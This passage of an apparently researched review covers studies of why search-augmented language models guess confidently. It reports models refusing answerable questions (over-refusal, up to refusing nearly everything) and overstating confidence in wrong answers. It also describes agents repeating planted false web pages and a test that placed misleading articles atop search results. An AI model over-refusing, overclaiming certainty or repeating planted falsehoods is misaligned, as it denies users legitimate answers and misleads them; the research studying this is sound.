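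Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage without changing the training examples. They added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, which had learned the question format but none of the new facts. The loss on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. The damage therefore required both unknown facts and an objective that let the model drift. Many developers add the same type of penalty, a KL penalty, in RL. The penalty also cut the loss on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, from 7.4 points to 1.7.

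The distribution of the new facts matters as well as their number. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes: birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small Qwen model about some of these people before fine-tuning and held back the others to supply new facts. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute were new, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, with smaller losses on the other attributes and on real-world questions.

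In a second version, Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known examples for one attribute with new facts. Accuracy fell slowly at first if the remaining known examples stayed in the training set. If they removed those examples, even a few new facts did severe damage. Adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it. The overall percentage of unfamiliar facts is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A company that fine-tuned its search model on a catalogue of entirely new products might do more harm than one that mixed the same entries with products the model already knew.

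### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also ran an experiment on refusals. They took a fine-tuning set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model, kept all the questions, and changed the example answer for every unknown fact to "I don't know". They report the accuracy of the attempted answers and the share of questions attempted, which imply these results for the early-stopped models:

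| Example answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 61.8% |

Both models were trained by ordinary imitation, and changing the example answers removed about 60% of the wrong answers. It also reduced the number of right answers by 6.7 per 100 questions. If the two models would have given the same answers apart from the refusals, about one in six refusals was unnecessary. This result is the most direct support for the data explanation's prediction about examples of declining to answer.

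The method relied on testing what this model knew, so another model trained on the same examples would learn to decline some questions it could answer and to answer some it could not.

### Unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning

In RL the model writes its own answers, so developers can change the data mainly by changing the questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. They replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini produced by, for example, deleting a necessary number. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was always 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable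 one, and 0 for anything else.

When the training data had no unanswerable problems, refusals became rarer during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 0.30 to 0.08. The next table compares the versions with 0% and 10% unanswerable problems. Its factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of questions that people judged unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located.

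| Model | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Accuracy, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

A modest change in the questions restored refusals in the three larger models. Most accuracy losses were 5 points or less, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

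The transfer from mathematics to factual questions is the most interesting result for AI search, but it is also the least certain. Shi and colleagues measured factual refusals only on unanswerable questions, so a model that declined almost every factual question would also score 0.94. The accuracy figures rule out blanket refusal in mathematics, but the experiment has no equivalent check for facts. It also tested questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, whereas a search system more often faces a question that has an answer it hasn't found.

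The training problems were also imperfect. Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and judged that about 87% met their standard. Some of the rest were probably still solvable, and the rule rewarded the model for giving up on those.

### When refusing pays

A short calculation shows why the share of unanswerable problems matters so much under an unchanged rule. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given everything the model can tell from reading it. Let p be the model's chance of being right if the question does have an answer. Then the expected rewards are:

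*refusing: u*

*answering: (1 − u)p*

Refusing is the better choice only if u > (1 − u)p, or equivalently p < u/(1 − u). If every training question has an answer, u is always zero, so the model never receives the rule's reward for refusing and has no more reason to refuse than under a correctness-only reward.

The value of u depends on the mix of questions and on the clues in each one. Here is an invented case. Suppose that 80% of unanswerable problems look as if a quantity is missing, that 5% of answerable ones look the same, and that the model can solve half of the answerable ones with this feature. For every 1,000 training problems, the total expected reward on the suspicious-looking ones is:

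| Unanswerable share | Suspicious and unanswerable | Suspicious but answerable | Reward for refusing them all | Reward for answering them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 8 | 24.75 |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 80 | 22.5 |
| 30% | 240 | 35 | 240 | 17.5 |

With these numbers, the best policy switches from answering to refusing when about 3% of the problems are unanswerable. Shi and colleagues' results show the same general pattern. Refusals stayed low in every model when 1% of the problems were unanswerable, but rose sharply in the three larger models when 10% were.

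Blaming "the reward" is therefore misleading if that means only the scoring rule, because the same rule can make either guessing or refusing the best policy, depending on the training questions. A developer could adopt a rule that rewards honest refusals and still produce a model that never refuses, because none of the training questions called for a refusal.

A model learns from the rewards it receives, which depend on both the training questions and the reward rule. Under a correctness-only reward, refusing earns zero whatever the share of unanswerable questions, so adding such questions would not make refusing worthwhile. Search-R1 has this kind of reward, so a developer who wanted it to refuse would have to change the rule. In the 0% version of Shi and colleagues' experiment, the rule was already suitable and only the questions had to change.

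### Why the smallest model barely changed

The incentive to refuse was the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics rose only from 0.00 to 0.01 when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. When 30% were unanswerable, its average refusal rate across the sets of unanswerable problems rose to about 0.9.

The model may have been worse at spotting missing information. In the invented case, suppose that half of the answerable problems looked suspicious to the model instead of 5%. Answering would then earn more than refusing at the 10% share (225 against 80) but less at the 30% share (175 against 240). This would produce the observed jump, but the model would also refuse about half of the answerable problems at the 30% share. Its accuracy on answerable problems should then have fallen, but it stayed at about 0.49 at shares from 1% to 30%.

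More likely, the model hardly ever refused, and RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If a model outputs "I don't know" once in 1,000 attempts and 10% of its problems are unanswerable, it will get its first reward for refusing after about 10,000 attempts on average. If 30% are unanswerable, it will take about 3,300 attempts.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues found the same obstacle in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), where they changed the reward instead of the questions. They trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on mathematics problems, scoring 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for "I don't know". Under this rule, refusing scores higher on average when the chance of being right is below 37.5%. But the model almost never refused before training, and after RL it did not refuse any of the roughly 100 test problems.

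Jha and colleagues then added an SFT stage before RL, in which the example answer to 30% of the questions was "I don't know". This time the model declined 39% of the test problems after RL, even though a refusal now lost it 0.5 points and was worthwhile only when its chance of answering correctly was below 25%. On multiple-choice medical questions, where the starting models already picked an "I don't know" option about 7% of the time, RL increased refusals without this SFT stage. With a reward of 0.3 for refusing, a Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 7% to 41%.

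The SFT examples taught the small model to decline questions, but not which ones to decline. With RL alone, it got 66% of the mathematics problems right and 34% wrong. With SFT before RL, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, so its precision fell from 66% to 57%. One likely reason is that Jha and colleagues chose at random the 30% of questions to be answered with "I don't know". However, precision was even lower (39%) when they used "I don't know" for the questions that the original model had got wrong. They suspect that this version contained too many refusals, since the model was declining about 60% of questions by the end of SFT. Gekhman and colleagues had much more success with a similar method, so the details of the examples seem to matter a lot.

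### Tracing stated confidence to its sources

Training examples may also teach a model how to talk about its own confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for such examples in the public training data of language models. They asked each model a question, then asked for the probability that its answer was right. For each of about 4,800 questions, their method, TracVC, retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. It then estimated each text's influence on the response by comparing the change that training on the text would make to the model with the change that would make the whole exchange more probable. Texts scored higher when the two changes were more similar.

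Xia and colleagues compared the texts about confidence in pairs with the texts on the topic of the question. For OLMo 2 13B, the topical texts scored higher in only about 44% of pairs. This fits a simple version of the data explanation, in which the model copies the way people express certainty without checking whether it has grounds to be certain. But for the other two OLMo models, the topical texts scored higher in most pairs, about 59% for OLMo 2 7B and 54% for the older OLMo 7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to surface patterns, but a single larger model is little evidence for that.

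Xia and colleagues also ran the calculation without the stated probability, and the balance between the two kinds of text hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could mean that the scores mostly reflect the wording of the question and the request, and do little to explain why the model wrote 95% instead of 60%.

Even without this problem, tracing would be weaker evidence than retraining. An influence score estimates how one small training step on a text would affect the finished model, not what the model would have been like without that text. Suppose 1,000 training texts contain the phrase "I am 95% confident". Each might receive a high score, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing, because the other 999 would have the same effect. Xia and colleagues note that such scores sometimes predict the results of retraining poorly. Their search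 for shared words also misses any text that taught the same habit in different words. Researchers who retrain the model on different examples can observe the effect directly in the new model.

### Calibrated examples before reinforcement learning

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested CalibSFT, a method that adds a stage of SFT on calibrated examples before RL. They had Qwen3-8B attempt each mathematics problem 50 times and gave every attempt a confidence figure. This figure was the average of the share of the 50 attempts that were right and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right answers get a confidence of 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The average confidence over all the attempts is then 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%, which matches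 the success rate.

The examples were also balanced so that low confidence figures were as common as high ones. The model learned how to state its confidence from all the selected attempts, but it learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it wouldn't copy its own mistakes.

This extra stage addresses the same problem that kept small models from learning to refuse. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and mostly gave a few high values, even when they were wrong. The researchers also prove that the strength of RL's effect on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model outputs it. Even if a reward favours an accurate "30%", it has almost no effect on a model that never outputs that value.

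Wang and colleagues tested five RL methods with and without the calibrated examples. The methods include Damani and colleagues' Brier reward and Ma and colleagues' separate scoring of reasoning and confidence. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, many of them trivia.

| RL method | Mathematics: without | Mathematics: with | Other questions: without | Other questions: with |
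|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

The examples improved every method, and average accuracy rose by slightly more than one point. The ECE on the other questions ranged from 0.240 to 0.480 across the five methods without the examples, and from 0.173 to 0.189 with them. On questions unlike those in training, the choice among these five rewards therefore mattered much less when the model started from calibrated examples.

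Before any RL, the examples alone reduced the ECE on the other questions from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. RL after the examples raised the AUROC above 0.71 for four of the five methods. The examples mainly corrected the overall level of confidence, and RL did more to teach the model to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

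All five methods already reward accurate confidence, so the results show that data can limit what a good reward achieves. They don't show that good data can keep a model calibrated under a bad reward. Wang and colleagues' main comparison includes correctness-only RL from the ordinary starting model, which left it badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.315 on mathematics and 0.515 on the other questions. It doesn't include correctness-only RL after training on the calibrated examples, which would be a more useful test for search agents trained with such a reward. Since that reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, the model might stay calibrated, or it might lose its calibration as training changed it in other ways.

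## Tests that switch search on or alter what it returns

Retrieved text can also make a model give confidently wrong answers more often, so it is an alternative explanation to both reinforcement learning and training data. To test it, researchers keep the trained model fixed and change only its inputs, either by adding a search tool or by choosing which passages the search returns. If the model then makes confident errors more often, a change in its rewards or training data can't be the reason.

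The audits couldn't make this comparison, because companies were changing their models and their search functions at the same time.

### The same questions with and without search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search. It used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with the two halves matched for subject and length. Some unanswerable questions had an unknown answer (who won the 2030 World Cup), some had a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some lacked context (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). With search, a model could query a recent copy of Wikipedia up to ten times. Another language model judged the responses, counting as abstentions those that declined to answer, asked for clarification, challenged the premise or expressed serious doubt.

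Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points) and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). The paper's figures for these changes, 24.0% and 12.8%, are relative.

Even seven points is too high for a typical model, because much of the fall comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose correct abstention dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average fall for the other eight was about 2.5 points. (The nine results without search also average 53.6%, not the printed 54.7%.) The breakdown by type of question shows how unusual Hermes was:

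| Correct abstention | Hermes3-3B: no search | Hermes3-3B: search | Other eight: no search | Other eight: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 80.5% | 35.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 83.4% | 33.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 32.2% | 13.2% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

The scoring could partly explain a fall of two or three points. Under a special rule for searches, the judge doesn't count a model as abstaining if it voices doubt but keeps searching or answering. The judge also disagreed with a human reviewer on 16 of 100 responses. An answer to a question with missing context isn't always false, either. "Atlanta" is a reasonable reply to the question about Georgia, but it counts as a failure here.

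The evidence is stronger for live web search, which is closer to what commercial products use. Six of the models were also tested with it, and correct abstention fell in all six, by 4 to 8 points compared with no search. The average was 52.5% without search, 50.2% with Wikipedia and 46.5% with the live web. *Sufficient Context* (2024) had already reported that models abstain less when given retrieved text, and often answer wrongly when that text doesn't contain enough information.

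In one example, the model Kimi K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that nobody had ever shown that Atlantis existed. After one search, the same model named a rock formation in Mauritania as the most promising location and gave its latitude and longitude.

### More searches and worse passages

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also varied how many searches they allowed o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. As the limit rose from 0 to 19, correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 62.5% to about 74%. The average of the two measures peaked at a limit of three searches. The cost per correct response, counting both text and searches, was more than 12 times as high at a limit of 19 as at 0.

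When the models searched a noisy collection of miscellaneous web text without Wikipedia, the cost per correct response rose to 3.6 times the Wikipedia figure, but correct abstention barely changed (50.1% against 50.2%). The live web gave the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest that its mixture of signals makes it harder to see that a question has no answer. If so, plausible but inconclusive pages may discourage abstention more than poor ones do.

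Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, controlled the passages more tightly. They gave models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be unhelpful or misleading. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets. The ranges show how ECE varied with the position of the correct passage.

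| Passages supplied | ECE |
|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 |
| With two on a related subject | 0.139–0.145 |
| With two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 |
| With two supporting a wrong answer | 0.445–0.525 |

On the two question sets for which confidence was plotted, adding unhelpful passages made the models more confident, even when the passages had nothing to do with the question. Contradictory passages, which supported a wrong answer, left confidence about the same, so the much larger calibration error with these passages must come mainly from lower accuracy.

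But in a separate comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated with retrieval than without it. They suggest that retrieved text about a subject may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge.

### Passages showing that there is no answer

A search on an unanswerable question seldom returns a page explaining why the question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues had a language model label the retrieved passages, and only 13% to 22% of those for unanswerable questions gave any reason to abstain from answering. Six models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time when every passage gave such a reason, but only 16% to 20% of the time when none did.

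These groups contain different questions, which weakens the comparison. A search about a well-known myth is likely to return pages calling it a myth, but the model would probably have recognised the myth anyway. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues therefore added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. This may understate the effect of reading such a document, because each search returned only three passages and many of the added documents may never have appeared in the results.

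Changing the instructions worked better. When the prompt warned that a question might be unanswerable and allowed "I don't know", correct abstention rose to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised correct abstention to 63.4%. The models could recognise many unanswerable questions that they would otherwise have answered. This supports the suspicion that agents such as Search-R1 guess partly because their prompts don't mention declining to answer.

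### Web search compared with running code

If reading search results makes a model more confident, other tools might do the same. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs a program the model writes and returns the output or an error message. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after RL with the tool. The search agent answered factual questions and the code agent solved mathematics problems. To compare confidence fairly, they used only questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

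| Questions | Tool | Average confidence in wrong answers: no tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

The model's confidence in its wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. Code only partly corrected the overconfidence, since the model was still almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

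Only the comparison between the model without a tool and the model given one before RL isolates the effect of the inputs. With search, that step accounts for 2.2 of the 6.9 points on Natural Questions and 5.2 of the 10.8 on HotpotQA. The rest appeared after RL, so this experiment is evidence that both training and retrieved text have an effect. It also suggests that RL doesn't always raise stated confidence, because confidence fell further when the model trained with code.

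Xuan and colleagues propose that the tools differ in the feedback they give. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then treat having searched as enough checking, and mistake a passage that merely shares words with the question for one that supports the answer.

This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of results and didn't test it. The tools came with different tasks, and confidence in wrong answers was already about ten points higher in mathematics before the model had any tool. Accuracy also fell on all three mathematics sets when the model first received the interpreter (from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500), so the model may have been less confident because it was struggling with the tool. A direct test would keep the questions the same and change only the feedback,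 for instance by hiding the error messages or having the search engine report when it found nothing relevant.

Noise in search results is also part of their explanation, but a later test complicates this. After RL with an ordinary correctness reward, the 3-billion-parameter agent got 34.8% of a set of hard factual questions right using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.61. With live web search, it got 76.2% right, so its ECE would have been only 0.24 even if it had reported 100% confidence every time. The live web may be noisier, but the agent's high confidence was better justified there because it was right much more often.

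### False pages that became confident answers

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how a false web page can become a confident answer. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, describes asking Perplexity for recent news in the field. The answer described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system, which never happened. Perplexity's two sources were marketing agencies' blog posts, which Ray identified as AI-generated. ChatGPT and Google's AI search products later gave confident accounts of the update's effects, although follow-up questions could lead a model to answer that the update wasn't real.

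Ray then published an invented story of her own, about a Google update in January 2026 that the company had approved over leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews repeated it, with her website as the only source. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

On a tip from Ray, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain ranked himself the best hot dog eater among technology journalists on a page of his little-visited personal website, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not do so, according to the BBC report that Ray quotes.

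Twenty-four hours is too short for a company to train its model on these pages, so the false claims must have come from retrieved text. The cases don't show why some systems relied on the pages and others were more careful. Claude may have been better at judging sources, or its search may not have returned the page.

Google told the BBC that such errors can arise from "data voids", subjects on which there are few good pages. Nobody else had written about the made-up hot-dog contest, so the systems had nothing to compare with Germain's page. When a Business Insider reporter later published a rival ranking with herself in first place, the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was because other pages, including his own BBC article explaining that the claim was false, had by then repeated it.

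Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how agents handle a false article when true ones are also available. They generated 15,476 articles about invented laws, companies and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In half the runs, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results. They prompted the agents to be sceptical and compare sources, and allowed them up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

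With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the older o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. Both models' stated confidence stayed high, and GPT-5 barely investigated further, averaging 6.6 searches and page reads instead of 6.5. People using the same search engine on a sample of 50 questions scored 98% without the article and 93% with it, so the true answers weren't hard to find. All six models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

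One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. Several articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, but one false article gave $8.7 million and called the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 also read several of the accurate articles but still answered $8.7 million, so finding accurate sources did not by itself prevent the error.

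### Repeating a source and going beyond it

The hot-dog answer was false, but it matched its source. A system can also make a claim that none of its sources supports. AI Overviews did both with Ray's story. It repeated the invented detail about pizza, then connected it to a real episode in 2024, when Google's AI had struggled with pizza questions. Her page was the only source for the invented update, so the system apparently made that connection itself.

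Search can lead a model to make an unsupported claim that isn't in the results. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, it replied without search that dragons are mythical. With search, it named two lizards, the Australian and Chinese water dragons, as possible predators of cotton rats. It said both lizards eat mice, and it seems to have extended this to cotton rats and reversed the question.

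Search can also return a source that is true but answers a different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents about slightly altered versions of test questions to the collections that search agents used. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points and by as much as 17.3. An agent could copy only correct claims from these documents and still give the user a wrong answer.

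These failures need different remedies. Checking an answer against its cited pages can catch an unsupported claim, but Germain's hot-dog ranking would pass because it appears on his page. This may be one reason Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between citation support and accuracy in health answers. To catch a repeated falsehood, the system has to evaluate the source or look for independent confirmation. It can also tell the user where the claim comes from. "Germain's own website ranks him first" would have been accurate and given readers a reason to doubt the ranking.

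The distinction also affects how much of an error training can explain. When a system repeats a false page, the falsehood comes from outside the model, and training can explain only why the model accepted the page so readily. An unsupported claim must come from the model's memory or reasoning, so explanations based on reinforcement learning or training data apply more directly.

### Where the response to weak evidence comes from

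Tests that change only the inputs show that retrieved text can cause confident errors in an already trained model. They can't show why the model responds to the text that way, and training may have taught it to. Hermes3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B give some evidence for this, because they share a pretrained model but were fine-tuned separately. When Xie, Gopinath and colleagues gave both models the same search tool, correct abstention fell by 33 points in Hermes and by only 4 in Llama. Their fine-tuning differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether examples or rewards were responsible for the difference.

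Liu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on about 2,000 examples of assessing each passage before stating a confidence level. In tests with misleading and irrelevant passages, average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Putting the rules those examples followed in the prompt, with no training, reduced it to 0.350, about half the improvement. The fine-tuned models had learned to be less sure when the evidence was weak, although one of the four lost about five points of accuracy.

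Xuan and colleagues achieved a similar result by changing the reward. They trained search agents on the same questions with the same search engine, and had them state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was

*1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one*

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight on confidence. A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. If the two weights are equal, the expected reward is highest when *q* matches the chance of being right, as with Damani and colleagues' Brier reward, but being right counts for relatively more. On HotpotQA, the 3-billion-parameter agent had an ECE of 0.286 with this reward and 0.699 with the ordinary one, and its accuracy was slightly higher (29.2% against 27.4%). The original Brier reward reduced the ECE further, to 0.148, but also lowered accuracy to 24.3%.

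A remedy that works doesn't identify the original cause, because better examples might correct a habit that a reward had created, or the reverse. Shah and Ozgur suggest that instruction tuning may teach models to read the top result and then answer, which works well as long as that result is reliable. They also suggest that developers train models to answer questions but not to question sources. The first suggestion points mainly to the examples, while the second could apply to examples or rewards. They present both as hypotheses, and their experiment can't show which is right because it didn't vary training.

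## Experiments on search agents that vary reward and data

The most direct way to compare the two explanations is to train search agents with different rewards or different training data and count how often they guess when a search fails. Several teams have done this. Most built on the Search-R1 recipe, so its details affect what their results can show.

### The standard recipe

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, and one page is usually enough to answer them. HotpotQA contains *multi-hop* questions, which require facts from at least two pages. The agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each query returns three passages. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key exactly.

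The recipe improves accuracy. Across seven question sets, the best 7-billion-parameter agent answered 43% of questions correctly, compared with 30% for a model of the same size that received search results but no RL.

Under this training recipe, declining to answer earns no reward, and every training question has an answer in the key. Either feature could teach an agent to guess, so if an agent stops saying "I don't know" after this training, the recipe alone doesn't show which one was responsible.

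Rewarding only correct answers also does little to improve how an agent searches. In *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way didn't search at all, repeated a query or wrote an invalid one on 23% of questions. It answered 20% of those questions correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. Some of this gap must arise because hard questions lead to repeated queries. But Wang, Wei and colleagues then trained an agent in two stages, rewarding it first for retrieving text that contained the answer and then for answering correctly. The share of questions with these search failures fell to 7%, and accuracy rose. A correctness-only reward can therefore leave an agent with more failed searches than necessary, and so more occasions to guess.

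### Search agents before and after reinforcement learning

In the comparison described earlier, Liu and colleagues used 80 questions from four sets to test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after another team trained it for correct answers. Refusals fell from 18.75% to 3.65%, while accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%. Wrong answers therefore rose from 40.0% to 45.1%. With so few questions, that rise could easily be due to chance, but two larger comparisons show a change in the same direction.

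One comes from the same paper. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct themselves with a correctness reward and tested it on the full versions of the four question sets. The other comes from Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, who trained the same model with an exact-match reward and tested it on seven sets. The percentages for these two comparisons follow from the published accuracy and precision:

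| Test | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 80 questions | Before RL | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| | After RL | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues, four full sets | Before RL | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| | After RL | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues, seven sets | Before RL | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| | After RL | 37% | 62% | 2% |

After RL, the agent Yang and colleagues tested attempted about 28 more questions per 100 but got only about 8 more right. Yang and colleagues required answers to match the answer key exactly, which counts some correct paraphrases as wrong, but they applied the same rule before and after RL.

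These comparisons are good evidence that the standard recipe removes refusals, but they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the questions, because the recipe includes both. Liu and colleagues' most useful result for separating them is a comparison of two rewards on the same 5,000 training questions. Their method, BAPO, adds 0.5 points for "I don't know" when none of the agent's attempts at a question was right, with some restrictions. On the four full sets, the BAPO agent got 51% right and 36% wrong, and declined 14%. It gave a quarter fewer wrong answers than the agent trained with the correctness reward, and about one fewer right answer per 100 questions.

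Changing only the reward therefore brought refusals back, as the reward explanation predicts. But Liu and colleagues also restored them without RL, by fine-tuning the model on its own correct searches and on "I don't know" responses to questions it had never solved. This version declined about 60% of the test questions and got 22% right and 19% wrong. A search agent can evidently learn to decline from example answers, although this one learned to decline far too often.

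### Changing the questions and the reward separately

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied both suspected causes in the same setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 multi-hop questions, with a prompt that allowed the answer "not enough information". In one series of runs, they replaced 10% to 30% of the training questions with unanswerable ones. In another, they kept the ordinary questions and gave a fixed reward for any refusal, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

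They ran each series from two starting points. In the "from scratch" runs, RL started directly from the instruction-tuned model. In the others, that model first went through SFT on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The table gives averages over three sets of ordinary questions.

| Starting point | Change | Right | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | None | 54.4% | 45.4% | 0.2% | 54.5% |
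| After SFT | 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| After SFT | Refusal reward of 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| From scratch | None | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| From scratch | 30% unanswerable questions | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% | 58.8% |
| From scratch | Refusal reward of 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |

After SFT, the new reward had a large effect and the new questions had almost none. When the agent was trained from scratch, the same questions made it decline more than half the time, while even a tiny reward for refusing made it refuse everything. The new reward gave higher precision after SFT (71% against 57%), but the new questions gave higher precision from scratch (59% against 0%). An experiment with only one starting point would therefore have supported only one of the two explanations.

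The two changes also have no common scale. We can't equate a 30% share of unanswerable questions with a refusal reward of 0.4, so we can't conclude from the table that one cause is, say, ten times as strong as the other.

The 1.8% refusal rate may not show the stubborn overconfidence that Zhang, Fan and colleagues describe, because their tests used ordinary questions with known answers. An agent that had learned to recognise the unanswerable training questions, and to decline only those, would also refuse almost no ordinary questions. A test on new unanswerable questions would have shown whether the training worked.

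The choice of SFT examples probably matters too. All 5,000 example searches ended in a correct answer, so the model had no refusals to imitate. When the researchers made 10% of the examples refusals, without any RL, the agent declined 10.9% of the test questions. Wrong answers fell from 47.0% to 36.6%, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Raising the share of refusals to 30% brought no further improvement.

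No run combined unanswerable questions with a reward for refusing ordinary ones, so we don't know whether the two changes would reinforce each other or whether the second would add little to the first. The team also didn't report what happens when an agent learns refusals from SFT examples and then goes through RL that rewards only correctness. That test would be particularly useful because many developers train in that order.

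### Questions without evidence

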